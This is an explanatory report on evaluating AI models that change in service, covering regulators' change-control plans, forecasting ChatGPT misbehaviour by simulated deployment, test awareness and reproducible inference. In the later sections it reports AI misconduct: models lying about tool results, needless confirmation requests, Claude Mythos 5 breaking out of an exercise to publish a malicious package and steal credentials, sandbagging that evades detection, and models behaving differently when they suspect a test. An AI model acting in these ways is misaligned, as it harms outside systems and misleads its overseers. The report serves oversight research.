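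A developer can still freeze the rules for what the system may save, which sources it may search and what it may do without asking, even though its memories and search results change. Evaluators could then test the system with many invented memories and recorded search results. A clean result would mean something like "this system fails on at most 0.1% of requests when its memories and search results resemble those tested". As with frozen weights, the bound holds only for use that resembles the test. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it ideal to test a system after every step of adaptation, but infeasible when the steps are frequent and differ from user to user.

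Developers can also leave memory out where a product doesn't need it. ChatGPT's "Fast answers", which OpenAI introduced in April 2026 for common factual questions, do not use past chats or memory.

Filters pose the opposite problem, since a developer could freeze them but often shouldn't. If someone finds a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, adding a new filter that evening protects users better than keeping the tested one until the next release. But the new filter might block harmless requests or interfere with another safeguard, so someone has to decide how much to test it before deploying it.

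## The case for approving a process of change

A developer could settle some of these decisions in advance by agreeing with a regulator that it may add filters at any time if each one passes a fixed set of tests, and that any other change needs fresh approval. Supporters of the third view would extend this arrangement to the weights. The argument for testing a frozen model assumes that model M does not change in service, while these supporters would assume that M changes only in ways that someone has examined beforehand.

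They want this because frozen models go out of date and repeat their mistakes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that if CodeBot's training ended in January, its training data would include nothing about a software library released in March. It could also make the same error in a customer's code even after a hundred corrections. Stored notes and search tools help only when the model finds the right note and follows it.

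### Testing many possible histories

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators study the paths a system's behaviour could take after release, which they call trajectory-centred evaluation. In their formal model, an update rule U changes the system's internal state z after each interaction, based on the input x, the output y and any feedback r:

z_new = U(z_old, x, y, r)

In a frozen system, z never changes. When a system learns, each copy's answers affect what its users say next, so the copy learns partly from the consequences of its own behaviour.

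The state is too large to examine directly, so Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise it in a behavioural profile. The profile covers capabilities, such as how well the system plans, and propensities, such as how often it refuses harmful requests. Psychologists similarly describe people by their traits rather than by everything that has happened to them. However, a profile leaves out individual facts, so two copies could have the same profile even if only one had memorised a customer's billing record.

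To find out which profiles a system could develop, evaluators would run many copies in a sandbox, a controlled environment cut off from real users. Each copy would learn from a different long series of interactions. Evaluators could write these interactions themselves, including attacks, use simulated users who react to what the system does, or let the system choose its own next task. At intervals they would switch learning off and give each copy ordinary tests, so every measurement would be of a temporarily frozen model. This would keep the model from learning from its own evaluations, which is one of the Initiative's worries, although a copy might still behave differently if it recognised the sandbox.

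Suppose evaluators simulate 300 histories of typical use and none leads to a dangerous profile. By the rule of three, they can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of such histories would. If a million people each had their own copy, up to 10,000 copies could still develop one. At 20 requests a day, six months of use comes to about 3,600 requests per copy, or more than a million for all 300. Testing each copy monthly with 3,000 prompts would add 5.4 million. Together, the simulation and testing would take over 2,000 times as many requests as a single 3,000-prompt test of a frozen model, and the result would cover only histories like the simulated ones. If the developer updated one central model from everybody's use, evaluators would have to simulate the entire customer base in each history.

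The sandbox would also supply data for predictive monitors. Each record would pair a copy's state and its next interactions with the profile that evaluators later measured, and a monitor would learn to predict the profile from the state and interactions. Once deployed, it could warn that a copy was likely to start complying with harmful requests, so that someone could intervene first. Its probabilities would need to be calibrated, so that about one in ten of the copies it gave a 10% chance of going wrong did so. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an early example, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up within one conversation, but predicting shifts over months of weight changes would be much harder.

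They expect sandbox histories to help most against accidental drift, and monitors to help most against attackers who steer a copy's learning. Today's filters would still catch plainly harmful output. But developers tune their monitoring tools to the version they release, so these tools could miss kinds of failure that the system develops later.

### When small differences grow

A monitor can make good forecasts only if similar states lead to similar behaviour. In a chaotic system they don't, because a small difference d₀ between two states grows roughly as d₀e^(λt), where t is time and λ is a positive number called the Lyapunov exponent. Weather is the standard example. Long-range forecasts fail because of this growth, even though meteorologists understand the governing equations well.

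Suppose the difference between two copies doubles every week, and a forecast becomes useless once that difference has grown 1,000-fold, which takes about ten weeks. If the evaluators measured the starting state ten times more precisely, they would gain only a little over three weeks. Forecasts might therefore be reliable one month ahead but worthless six months ahead, even with better measurement.

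A sandbox could also miss some outcomes. A learning system may have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour it tends to settle into and stay in. Users can strengthen an attractor by rewarding that behaviour. If all 300 simulated histories settle into harmless patterns, the system may be safe, or a rare sequence of inputs may still lead to a harmful one. An attacker would look for that sequence, and the harmful behaviour could last long after the attack ended.

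One pair of copies that drift rapidly apart is enough to show that a system is chaotic somewhere, but no finite number of pairs that stay close together can rule chaos out. Similarly, no finite number of tests can rule out undiscovered attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue only that language models that learn in service could plausibly have both problems, and they want evaluators to start looking for them in systems that already adapt through context and memory.

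They also suggest that a developer could limit how much a system learns between checks, and could pause or reverse its learning when a monitor can no longer predict the system. With tight limits, the system would be frozen much of the time and would resemble a product with frequent releases.

### Drift limits, logs and continuous certification

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists four possible responses to models that learn while in use and says that none is fully developed.

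The first is a drift limit. A deployed model would have to stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and moving further would trigger a new evaluation. The Initiative does not specify how to measure this distance. The distance between two sets of weights is easy to calculate but is a poor guide to which answers have changed. A limit on behaviour would be more useful, such as the earlier example of allowing new failures on at most 0.05% of requests.

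But evaluators would need about 6,000 sampled prompts with no new failures to show that an update met this limit. They could instead test the updated model on 3,000 prompts and, if none failed, establish a new bound of 0.1% without using the results from before the update. A drift limit therefore saves work only when drift is easier to measure than failure.

Comparing two versions might take less work when their outputs are short. Evaluators could compare the versions' output probabilities using the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the versions give to any set of answers. If this distance averages 0.05% over the pool of prompts, the failure rate cannot have risen by more than 0.05 percentage points, whatever counts as a failure, and nobody has to grade the answers. But small differences add up over a long text. If the versions differ by 0.1%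 at each token, the distance for a 500-token answer could be as high as 39%, which would rule out only very large increases in the failure rate. The method is therefore much better suited to a model that outputs "malignant" or "benign" than to one that writes essays.

The second proposal, update logs, would record what a model learned from its users and when. If CodeBot passed a test on exploits in April and failed it in May, investigators could read the conversations that produced the updates in between. They might not find a single cause, since one update can combine thousands of conversations. The log would also be full of users' private material, so it would be hard to share with outsiders.

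The Initiative also suggests separating stable parts of a model, which would hold its safety behaviour, from adaptable parts that learn. An auditor could then confirm that the stable part was the file evaluators had tested. This would be limited evidence of safety because, as Knoche's argument implies, what the adaptable part learned could stop the model from refusing a request even if the stable part never changed. Current models also have no such separation.

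Under continuous certification, regulators would monitor a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. Auditors would need ongoing access to the training data, the updates and the current weights, so they would have to work much more closely with developers than they do now. They would get evidence about the version currently in use, but some of it would come from failures that had already reached users.

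Researchers might eventually be able to check a model's internal mechanisms after every update. The Initiative imagines identifying 50 internal features that produce refusals and confirming that they survive, which could give a warning before behaviour changed. Current methods for studying these mechanisms assume that the model doesn't change, so a way to do this check doesn't exist yet.

### Change plans for medical devices

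Medical regulators already approve some changes in advance. Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again for each one. The agency explains what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the current edition, which FDA issued in August 2025, asks for the same three parts:

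- a description of the planned changes, including how the device should perform after each one
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update, with pass marks set beforehand
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together

The protocol has to keep the test data away from the people who develop the model. It should also prevent them from learning too much about the data through repeated testing, a problem that grows the more often they update. If an update fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the update is not released.

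The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original device. Suppose a company compared each update to a patient monitor only with the previous version, and allowed each one to lower the share of emergencies detected by up to one percentage point. After ten updates, the monitor could be ten points worse, even though every update had passed. Comparing each update with the original as well prevents this, but the company has to keep a fixed version as the reference.

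The guidance covers devices that update themselves, a process FDA calls continuous learning. Manufacturers must state whether a change will be automatic, how often updates will happen, and whether all devices will change together or separately at each hospital. The agency says it will consider plans for automatic updates, but it notes that such updates add complexity and suggests limiting what they can change.

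Its worked examples are more conservative. All six devices are hypothetical, and in each permitted change to a model the manufacturer retrains it, tests it and then releases an update. The guidance gives no count of authorised devices that learn continuously, if there are any. It therefore shows that a regulator can approve a series of planned releases, and is only weak evidence that one can approve in-service learning. The examples do show how narrow the plans are:

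| Hypothetical device | Change allowed under its plan | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms, with detection of emergencies kept within a set margin | A claim to predict emergencies before they begin |
| Skin lesion software | Use with two more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
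| Ventilator software | Better settings for patients with a particular condition | The same improvement, tested against a different standard from the planned one |
| Feeding tube software | Better detection of misplaced tubes on X-rays | Detection of collapsed lungs |

In the patient monitor example, the manufacturer retrains the model to catch more emergencies and finds that the model can now also predict them. The new ability could be valuable, but the plan has no method for testing it, so the manufacturer has to apply again before advertising it.

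The UK regulator's *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, a set of principles agreed with the US and Canadian regulators, likewise limits plans to specific changes within a device's original purpose. A plan can include ways to detect a failing change and stop or reverse it. The limits have legal force in the US, where a manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, which the FDA can seize.

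### Changed systems under EU law

The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. After a "substantial modification", the law treats it as a new system, which needs a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a change is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee or plan it, and if it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. (CERRE is a think tank, and members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared.)

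According to *Recital 128* of the Act, changes a system makes as it continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them during the conformity assessment. A provider could therefore let a high-risk system learn from its users without seeking approval for each update, as long as the changes stayed within the limits it had set.

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that regularly retrains its recruitment software on the last twelve months of applications. The software might gradually become better at judging one demographic group and worse at judging another. Whether that requires a new assessment could depend on how broadly the provider described future changes at the start. Providers therefore have a reason to describe them broadly, but an assessor would learn very little from a vague plan. FDA's preference for a small number of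 specific, testable changes seems safer.

Even a well-tested change to one AI system can cause problems in others that rely on it. CERRE imagines a hospital in which one system estimates the risk of surgery, a second uses its scores to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses them to set alarm thresholds after the operation. The first system's vendor recalibrates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. Its scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse even though it hasn't changed. Neither approving one component's process of change nor freezing its weights covers the system as a whole.

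No provider has had to rely on the learning exception yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems put on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether gradual learning could add up to a significant change in design. In June 2026, the Commission was still working on guidelines on substantial modification.

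General-purpose models have separate obligations. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers of the most advanced models to send the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update the report if that explanation no longer holds, for instance because further training has materially changed what the model can do. They must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. A model that learned daily could change about 180 times between scheduled updates, and the developer itself would have to notice if one of those changes mattered.

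### From a narrow device to a general model

A change plan works for feeding tube software because the tube is either in the right place or it isn't. Radiologists can label a set of X-rays, and the manufacturer can count the model's errors before and after an update. The labels are imperfect, and FDA asks manufacturers how they will handle disagreement between clinicians. But the clinicians are disagreeing about a single question, which stays the same from one version to the next.

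A general model answers millions of different questions, many of which have no agreed right answer. Developers of narrow systems can run comprehensive tests after each step of learning, as Pacchiardi and colleagues accept, but developers of general systems that learn from each user cannot. CERRE identifies a similar legal difficulty, which is that the rules on substantial modification compare a changed system with the version that was assessed, but general-purpose systems usually have no initial assessment that defines their intended purpose. If the developer later lets such a system use tools and plan its own work, the system may gradually come to be used for a high-risk purpose that nobody chose.

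A narrow plan also depends on the manufacturer knowing roughly where to look for side effects. Training a general model for one trait can change a seemingly unrelated one, as when rewarding a "nerdy" personality made one model mention goblins more often. The maker of the hypothetical patient monitor noticed its new ability while testing the signals the device was built to analyse, but a general model could become better at something dangerous that nobody had thought to test. Users also want a general model to learn new skills, so requiring new approval for every new ability would stop its learning almost immediately.

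Parts of the approach could still carry over. A developer could commit to measurable limits on particular behaviours, such as the rate at which a model helps with a defined set of dangerous requests, and stop any update that exceeded them. It could also compare each version with both the previous one and the one that outside evaluators had tested. Approval would then cover the listed behaviours, and monitoring would cover the rest.

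Cursor's coding model, Composer, is a plausible place to start. Its updates already follow a fixed cycle, and programmers can check much of its work by running the code. To turn this cycle into an approved process, Cursor would need to publish its pass marks and let an outsider check the results. Cursor would also need to keep monitoring the model after release, because the version that learned to put off risky edits had passed its tests.

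## Do tests before release predict behaviour in service?

Even if a model's weights stay fixed after testing, it may misbehave more or less often with real users than it did in the tests, because the users' requests and the software around the model are different. A company that has both its test results and its users' conversations can measure the difference, as OpenAI has done for several of the models behind ChatGPT.

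### Simulating a release with old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried out a new model on conversations that people had already had with an older one. To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave when it replaced GPT-5.2, they worked in five steps:

1. They drew a random sample of users' messages from GPT-5.2 conversations, stripped out identifying details, and kept each conversation up to that message.
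2. They deleted GPT-5.2's reply and had GPT-5.4 write a new one.
3. They ran an automated search through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had seen before.
4. They fixed a set of grading instructions, one for each kind of misbehaviour, and counted how often each kind occurred.
5. After the release, they applied the same instructions to GPT-5.4's real conversations and compared the rates.

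The study covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight. For GPT-5.4 they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and filed new ones on 20 April. By then the model was in service, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

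### Predicted and observed rates

The table gives GPT-5.4's predicted and observed rates for eight of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies. The observed rates come from the second and third weeks after release. The error is the larger rate divided by the smaller.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× |
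| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

Some of these forecasts were very accurate. GPT-5.4 misreported or invented tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation had predicted almost exactly that increase. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

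The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do a sum and behaves as though it had run a search. The behaviour was forecast to nearly disappear, but it tripled.

OpenAI's conventional tests for disallowed content use what it calls Challenging Prompts, real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. They are chosen to be difficult, so models fail them far more often than they fail in ordinary use, but a change in the score might still show whether a new model will be better or worse. Across the three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them and the Challenging Prompts in seven. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test couldn't register a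 change.

A simpler forecast, that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one, was harder to beat. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would do better, but the results did not support it. Simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average, partly because GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many of them. Simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Developers most need to know about those categories, but they can't tell before a release which ones they will be.

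The simulation also estimated exact rates better than the Challenging Prompts did in six of nine categories. The researchers don't count this as confirmation, because they corrected a mistake in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

Simulation can also find problems that nobody has thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers report that their automated search would have found it before that release. But they ran this check after the release, and it covers only one fairly common behaviour.

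OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The main study also left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their next step can depend on files and servers that may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the researchers were trying to forecast. For sessions in which OpenAI staff used Codex, the researchers had a second model simulate the tools' responses. A third model then compared each simulated session with a real one and had to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the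 50% expected from guessing, once the second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

Outside testers don't have ChatGPT's logs. When the researchers used WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that errors with WildChat were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents than for other kinds.

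### Why the model has to stay the same

To learn from a bad forecast, the researchers need to know what caused it. Write r(X→Y) for the predicted rate, which comes from running the new model X on the old model Y's conversations, and r(X) for the rate they observe once X is in service. After the release they can also run X on X's own conversations, which gives r(X→X). The error then splits into two factors:

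r(X) / r(X→Y) = [r(X) / r(X→X)] × [r(X→X) / r(X→Y)]

The factor r(X) / r(X→X) compares real and simulated replies from the same model to the same kind of conversation, so it measures how far the simulated environment differs from the real one. Only the conversations differ between r(X→X) and r(X→Y), so the factor r(X→X) / r(X→Y) measures the effect of people using X differently from Y. For example, if the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000, the observed rate is 30, and running X on its own conversations gives 20, then the environment accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the change in conversations for a factor of 2.

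For GPT-5.4, the biggest errors came mainly from the environment. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since fixed. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the median error from the environment is down to a factor of 1.2.

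This calculation assumes that X is a single model. If X had learned from its users and become X′ by the time the researchers checked its behaviour, the error would include a third factor, the difference between X and X′. They could still separate that difference from the rest of the error if they had saved every version and knew which one wrote each reply. But if the model changed daily, they would be checking one forecast against 14 models over the two-week window.

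The simulation also has to stay the same. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation so much in the meantime.

However, fixed weights don't guarantee a fixed rate of misbehaviour. The researchers tracked the rates weekly and found that, in a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models. System prompt updates explain some of this. OpenAI also says it keeps working on models after launch, so one name may have covered more than one snapshot. But some of the variation presumably came from users, whose requests change with the seasons and the news. A forecast based on one month's conversations can therefore be wrong for the next month's, even if nobody has changed the model.

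### When a model recognises a test

The same weights can also behave differently in a test if something in the prompt shows that it is a test. Researchers use the terms "evaluation awareness" and "test awareness" for a model's ability or tendency to detect that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, its results will make it look safer than it is.

Williams and colleagues measured test awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

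| What they measured | Real conversations | Simulated deployment | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often GPT-5.2, when asked, classed a session as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| How often its reasoning stated that someone was testing its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1–27% in alignment tests, 0% in tests of ability |
| How often it reasoned about who might be grading or monitoring it | 0.12% | 0.08% | 1–76% |

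GPT-5.2 identified tests mostly from obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The three measures can disagree. For example, GPT-5.2 recognised nearly every test of ability when asked, but never stated in its reasoning that someone was testing its alignment. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

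Other developers have begun to make similar comparisons. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam mentions being in a test about as often in most of its safety evaluations as in real use.

Old conversations contain few chances for a model to do something disastrous, so testers also have to invent situations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, wrote scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research. A second model simulates the user and the tools' responses.

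*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute checked whether models could tell its simulations from real work. The researchers collected records of institute staff using Claude Code, summarised the task in each, and ran the same tasks in their simulated environment. They then showed a model one real and one simulated session and asked which was more likely to be the test. Separately, they loaded a single session into the model's context and asked the model whether it had just been in a test.

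On ordinary tasks, most models did worse than chance in the paired comparison. The best, a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But all the models Souly and colleagues checked were much better at telling the sabotage scenarios from real work, often because the situation seemed unusually sensitive. The simulated environment was therefore fairly convincing, but the sabotage tasks aroused suspicion. The researchers think this may be partly unavoidable, because companies probably don't yet give models such high-stakes work. If companies did, the models might suspect a test there too, and the test results would still be a reasonable guide to behaviour in service.

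The institute found no sabotage by any of the four models it tested. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might attempt sabotage only when confident nobody would notice. They also had trouble accessing the pre-release snapshot and used the released Opus 4.5 for one comparison. They expected this to make little difference, because the two had given very similar results on other measures.

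The effect of test awareness on what models do is less clear. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test, and in 39% of the others. This doesn't prove that suspicion made it more careful, since the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look most like tests. In one episode, the model reasoned that the right answer in a test might be to refuse, but went ahead.

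### What Anthropic's audits missed

Treating a situation as a test can also lead a model to behave worse. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises of a kind Anthropic regularly runs before release. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software, while repeatedly stating that its surroundings were simulated. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

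Anthropic had seen milder recklessness and biased reasoning in its models before. But it admits that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It also identified a gap in its testing, which had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets.

Anthropic has since built an exercise like this on a simulated internet, alongside experiments that replay the original incidents. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. So the tendency was easy to bring out once someone had thought of the right situation, and the earlier audits could have missed it without any change in the weights. The 82% doesn't predict the rate in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the model and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar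 conditions arise in service. In every harmful run, the model also expressed the correct belief that something about the situation was fake.

The audits had given one faint signal. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained only one of them on tasks that rewarded accepting failure when there was no legitimate way to succeed. The other version did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because staff found it more usable, and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. More testing might have shown that the difference was real, but not necessarily how much it would matter in a situation the tests did not cover. Similarly, OpenAI's tests failed to catch the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update in 2025.

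Anthropic is adding tests with thousands of steps, impossible tasks and several agents working together. It still regards finding every failure before release as an unsolved problem, because a model could misbehave in so many conditions.

### The assumptions behind a safety claim

Tests for dangerous abilities usually follow the same reasoning. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for them, and try to get the model to do those tasks. If it can't, they conclude that it probably lacks the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out three assumptions that this reasoning needs:

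- **Coverage:** the evaluators have considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm. Anthropic's audits fell short here, because nobody had thought of an impossible exercise with a live internet connection.
- **Valid proxies:** a model that fails the stand-in task would also fail at the real one. A model might fail to break into a practice server, for example, and still get into a real company by tricking an employee.
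- **Adequate elicitation:** the evaluators have got the model to show everything it can do. They could miss an ability because they used poor prompts or tools, or because the model held back.

Barnett and Thiergart think these assumptions are easier to justify for misuse by people than for harm that a model causes on its own. Evaluators can study what criminals know, and they can work with a version of the model that has had no safety training, which the public never gets. But a model acting on its own might find a way to cause harm that no human would think of, or do badly in tests on purpose.

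Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is now a practical concern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to underperform strategically, it could do so undetected. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Most of this evidence comes from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows that Astra can sandbag undetected but not that it does so unprompted.

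*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also requires that a good result reflect a general property of the model and not just practice at passing that kind of test. OpenAI checked for this in some of Astra's jailbreak tests by taking half the prompts from an attacking model it had not used to produce training data.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions, justify them to outside experts, and halt development if the justification is inadequate. They also believe many of these assumptions can't currently be justified, so their rule would probably halt a good deal of work immediately. Publication and outside review would be useful even without the halt, because readers could see which dangers a clean test result covers.

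Freezing the weights prevents errors caused by the model changing between the test and its use, but it makes none of these assumptions safer. It also makes evaluators' oversights easier to correct later. When Anthropic ran its new exercise on Mythos 5, it was testing the same model that its audits had examined. If Mythos 5 had been learning in the meantime, Anthropic could not have told whether the fault it found was old or new.

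## Can the same weights be made to give the same output?

A model with fixed weights can give different answers to the same prompt. Some of the variation comes from the sampler's random choices, and a developer can remove it by recording and reusing the random seed. The rest comes from the chips' rounding errors, which change with how busy the server is. Removing that variation requires either a detailed log or slower software.

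### Seeds and rounding

A computer generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. According to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), most modern serving software draws random noise for each token, multiplies it by the temperature, adds the result to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. In the earlier example, "all" scored 1.2 and "the" scored 0.9. If the seed gives "all" noise of 0.3 and "the" noise of 0.8, their totals at a temperature of 1 are 1.5 and 1.7, so the software picks "the". Anyone who uses the same seed will get the same result, as long as the scores are the same.

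The scores sometimes differ slightly. When Karvonen and colleagues recomputed answers with the original seed, checking each token against the same preceding text, over 98% of the tokens matched. But if 2% of tokens differed at random, a 100-token answer would match in full only about 13% of the time.

The mismatches come from rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number holds only about seven significant digits, and near 100 million it can represent only every eighth whole number. So (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, because the large numbers cancel first. But 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0, because the computer cannot store −99,999,999 in this format and rounds it to −100,000,000. Language models add up long lists of numbers at every step, often in even less precise 16-bit formats, so the order of addition affects the scores.

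### How other people's requests change an answer

Servers process many users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the chips. Batches tend to be larger when the server is busier. For each batch, the software chooses kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip. The fastest way to add up a list of numbers depends on how many lists there are.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chip that has two processors and adds four numbers for each request. With one request, each processor adds two of the numbers, and the chip then combines the two sums. With four requests, there is enough work for each processor to handle whole requests, so it adds all four numbers in a request from left to right. Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 100,000,000 and −100,000,000. The first method gives 3 + 0, or 3. The second gives 0, because the chip rounds 100,000,003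 to 100,000,000 before it subtracts.

The numerical differences between runs are usually tiny, and most don't change anything a user would see. They matter when two tokens have almost equal scores, because a tiny error can then change which one the model picks. That token becomes part of the input for every later step, so the two answers can diverge completely.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the American AI company Thinking Machines, measured how often this happens. The researchers gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token so that the sampler added no randomness. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. They first differed on his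 birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Later near-ties between tokens must have produced the other differences.

Thinking Machines found that outputs rarely differ because a chip's processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, though many engineers had blamed this. A chip that repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times gave the same result every time. The server would also give the same outputs if it received exactly the same requests in the same batches, but no user controls other users' requests.

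### What to record for an exact rerun

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, write a model's output as a function. Without one term that is specific to their own system, it is:

y = F(x, s; M, D, B)

Here x is the prompt, s is the seed, M is the model's code and weights, D is the hardware and software that run it, and B is the state of the batch, including the other requests in it. Freezing the weights fixes only part of M. To get y again, someone must also fix x, s and D, and then either record B or make the software give the same output whatever B is.

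In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) used ordinary serving software on Nvidia chips and got exactly the same numbers from repeated runs after fixing the type of chip, the software versions, the number format, the way the model was divided among chips, and the batch size. Different chips of the same type, rented from two companies, also gave identical numbers. The number of other requests in the batch could change the result, but their content never did. For prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, the number of other requests had no effect either while the model was reading the prompt.

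An operator who installs a routine software update can't assume that old answers will still be reproducible. A model's internal values changed by 1–5% between versions 11.8 and 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips, but did not change at all between 12.8 and 12.9 on the chip Cankaya tested.

The results of a few kernels do depend on which processor finishes first, because these kernels use atomic additions, in which several processors add to one running total in whatever order they arrive. Logging the settings isn't enough to repeat that order. Cankaya found this only in some kernels that unpack compressed weights. One compressed version of Qwen3 8B gave identical results with one kernel and varying results with another, so whether the same weights gave reproducible output depended on a software option.

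Recording the batch size may also not be enough to reproduce an output from some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few specialised parts of the network. Karvonen and colleagues note that when each part has limited capacity, the route a token takes can depend on the other tokens in the batch. An exact rerun would then also need the other users' requests, which raises a privacy problem. Cankaya saw no such effect in tests that included several mixture-of-experts models.

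Cankaya's list of what to log covers the arithmetic and deliberately leaves out the sampler. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, a description of their company's service for rerunning disputed AI outputs, add the seed, the sampling rules and any outside documents that the prompt refers to. Together, the two lists come to this:

| What to log | Why an exact rerun needs it |
|---|---|
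| The complete input, including memories and tool results | Any difference in the text can change every later token |
| The weights, in the number format used for serving | Compressing the weights changes the scores |
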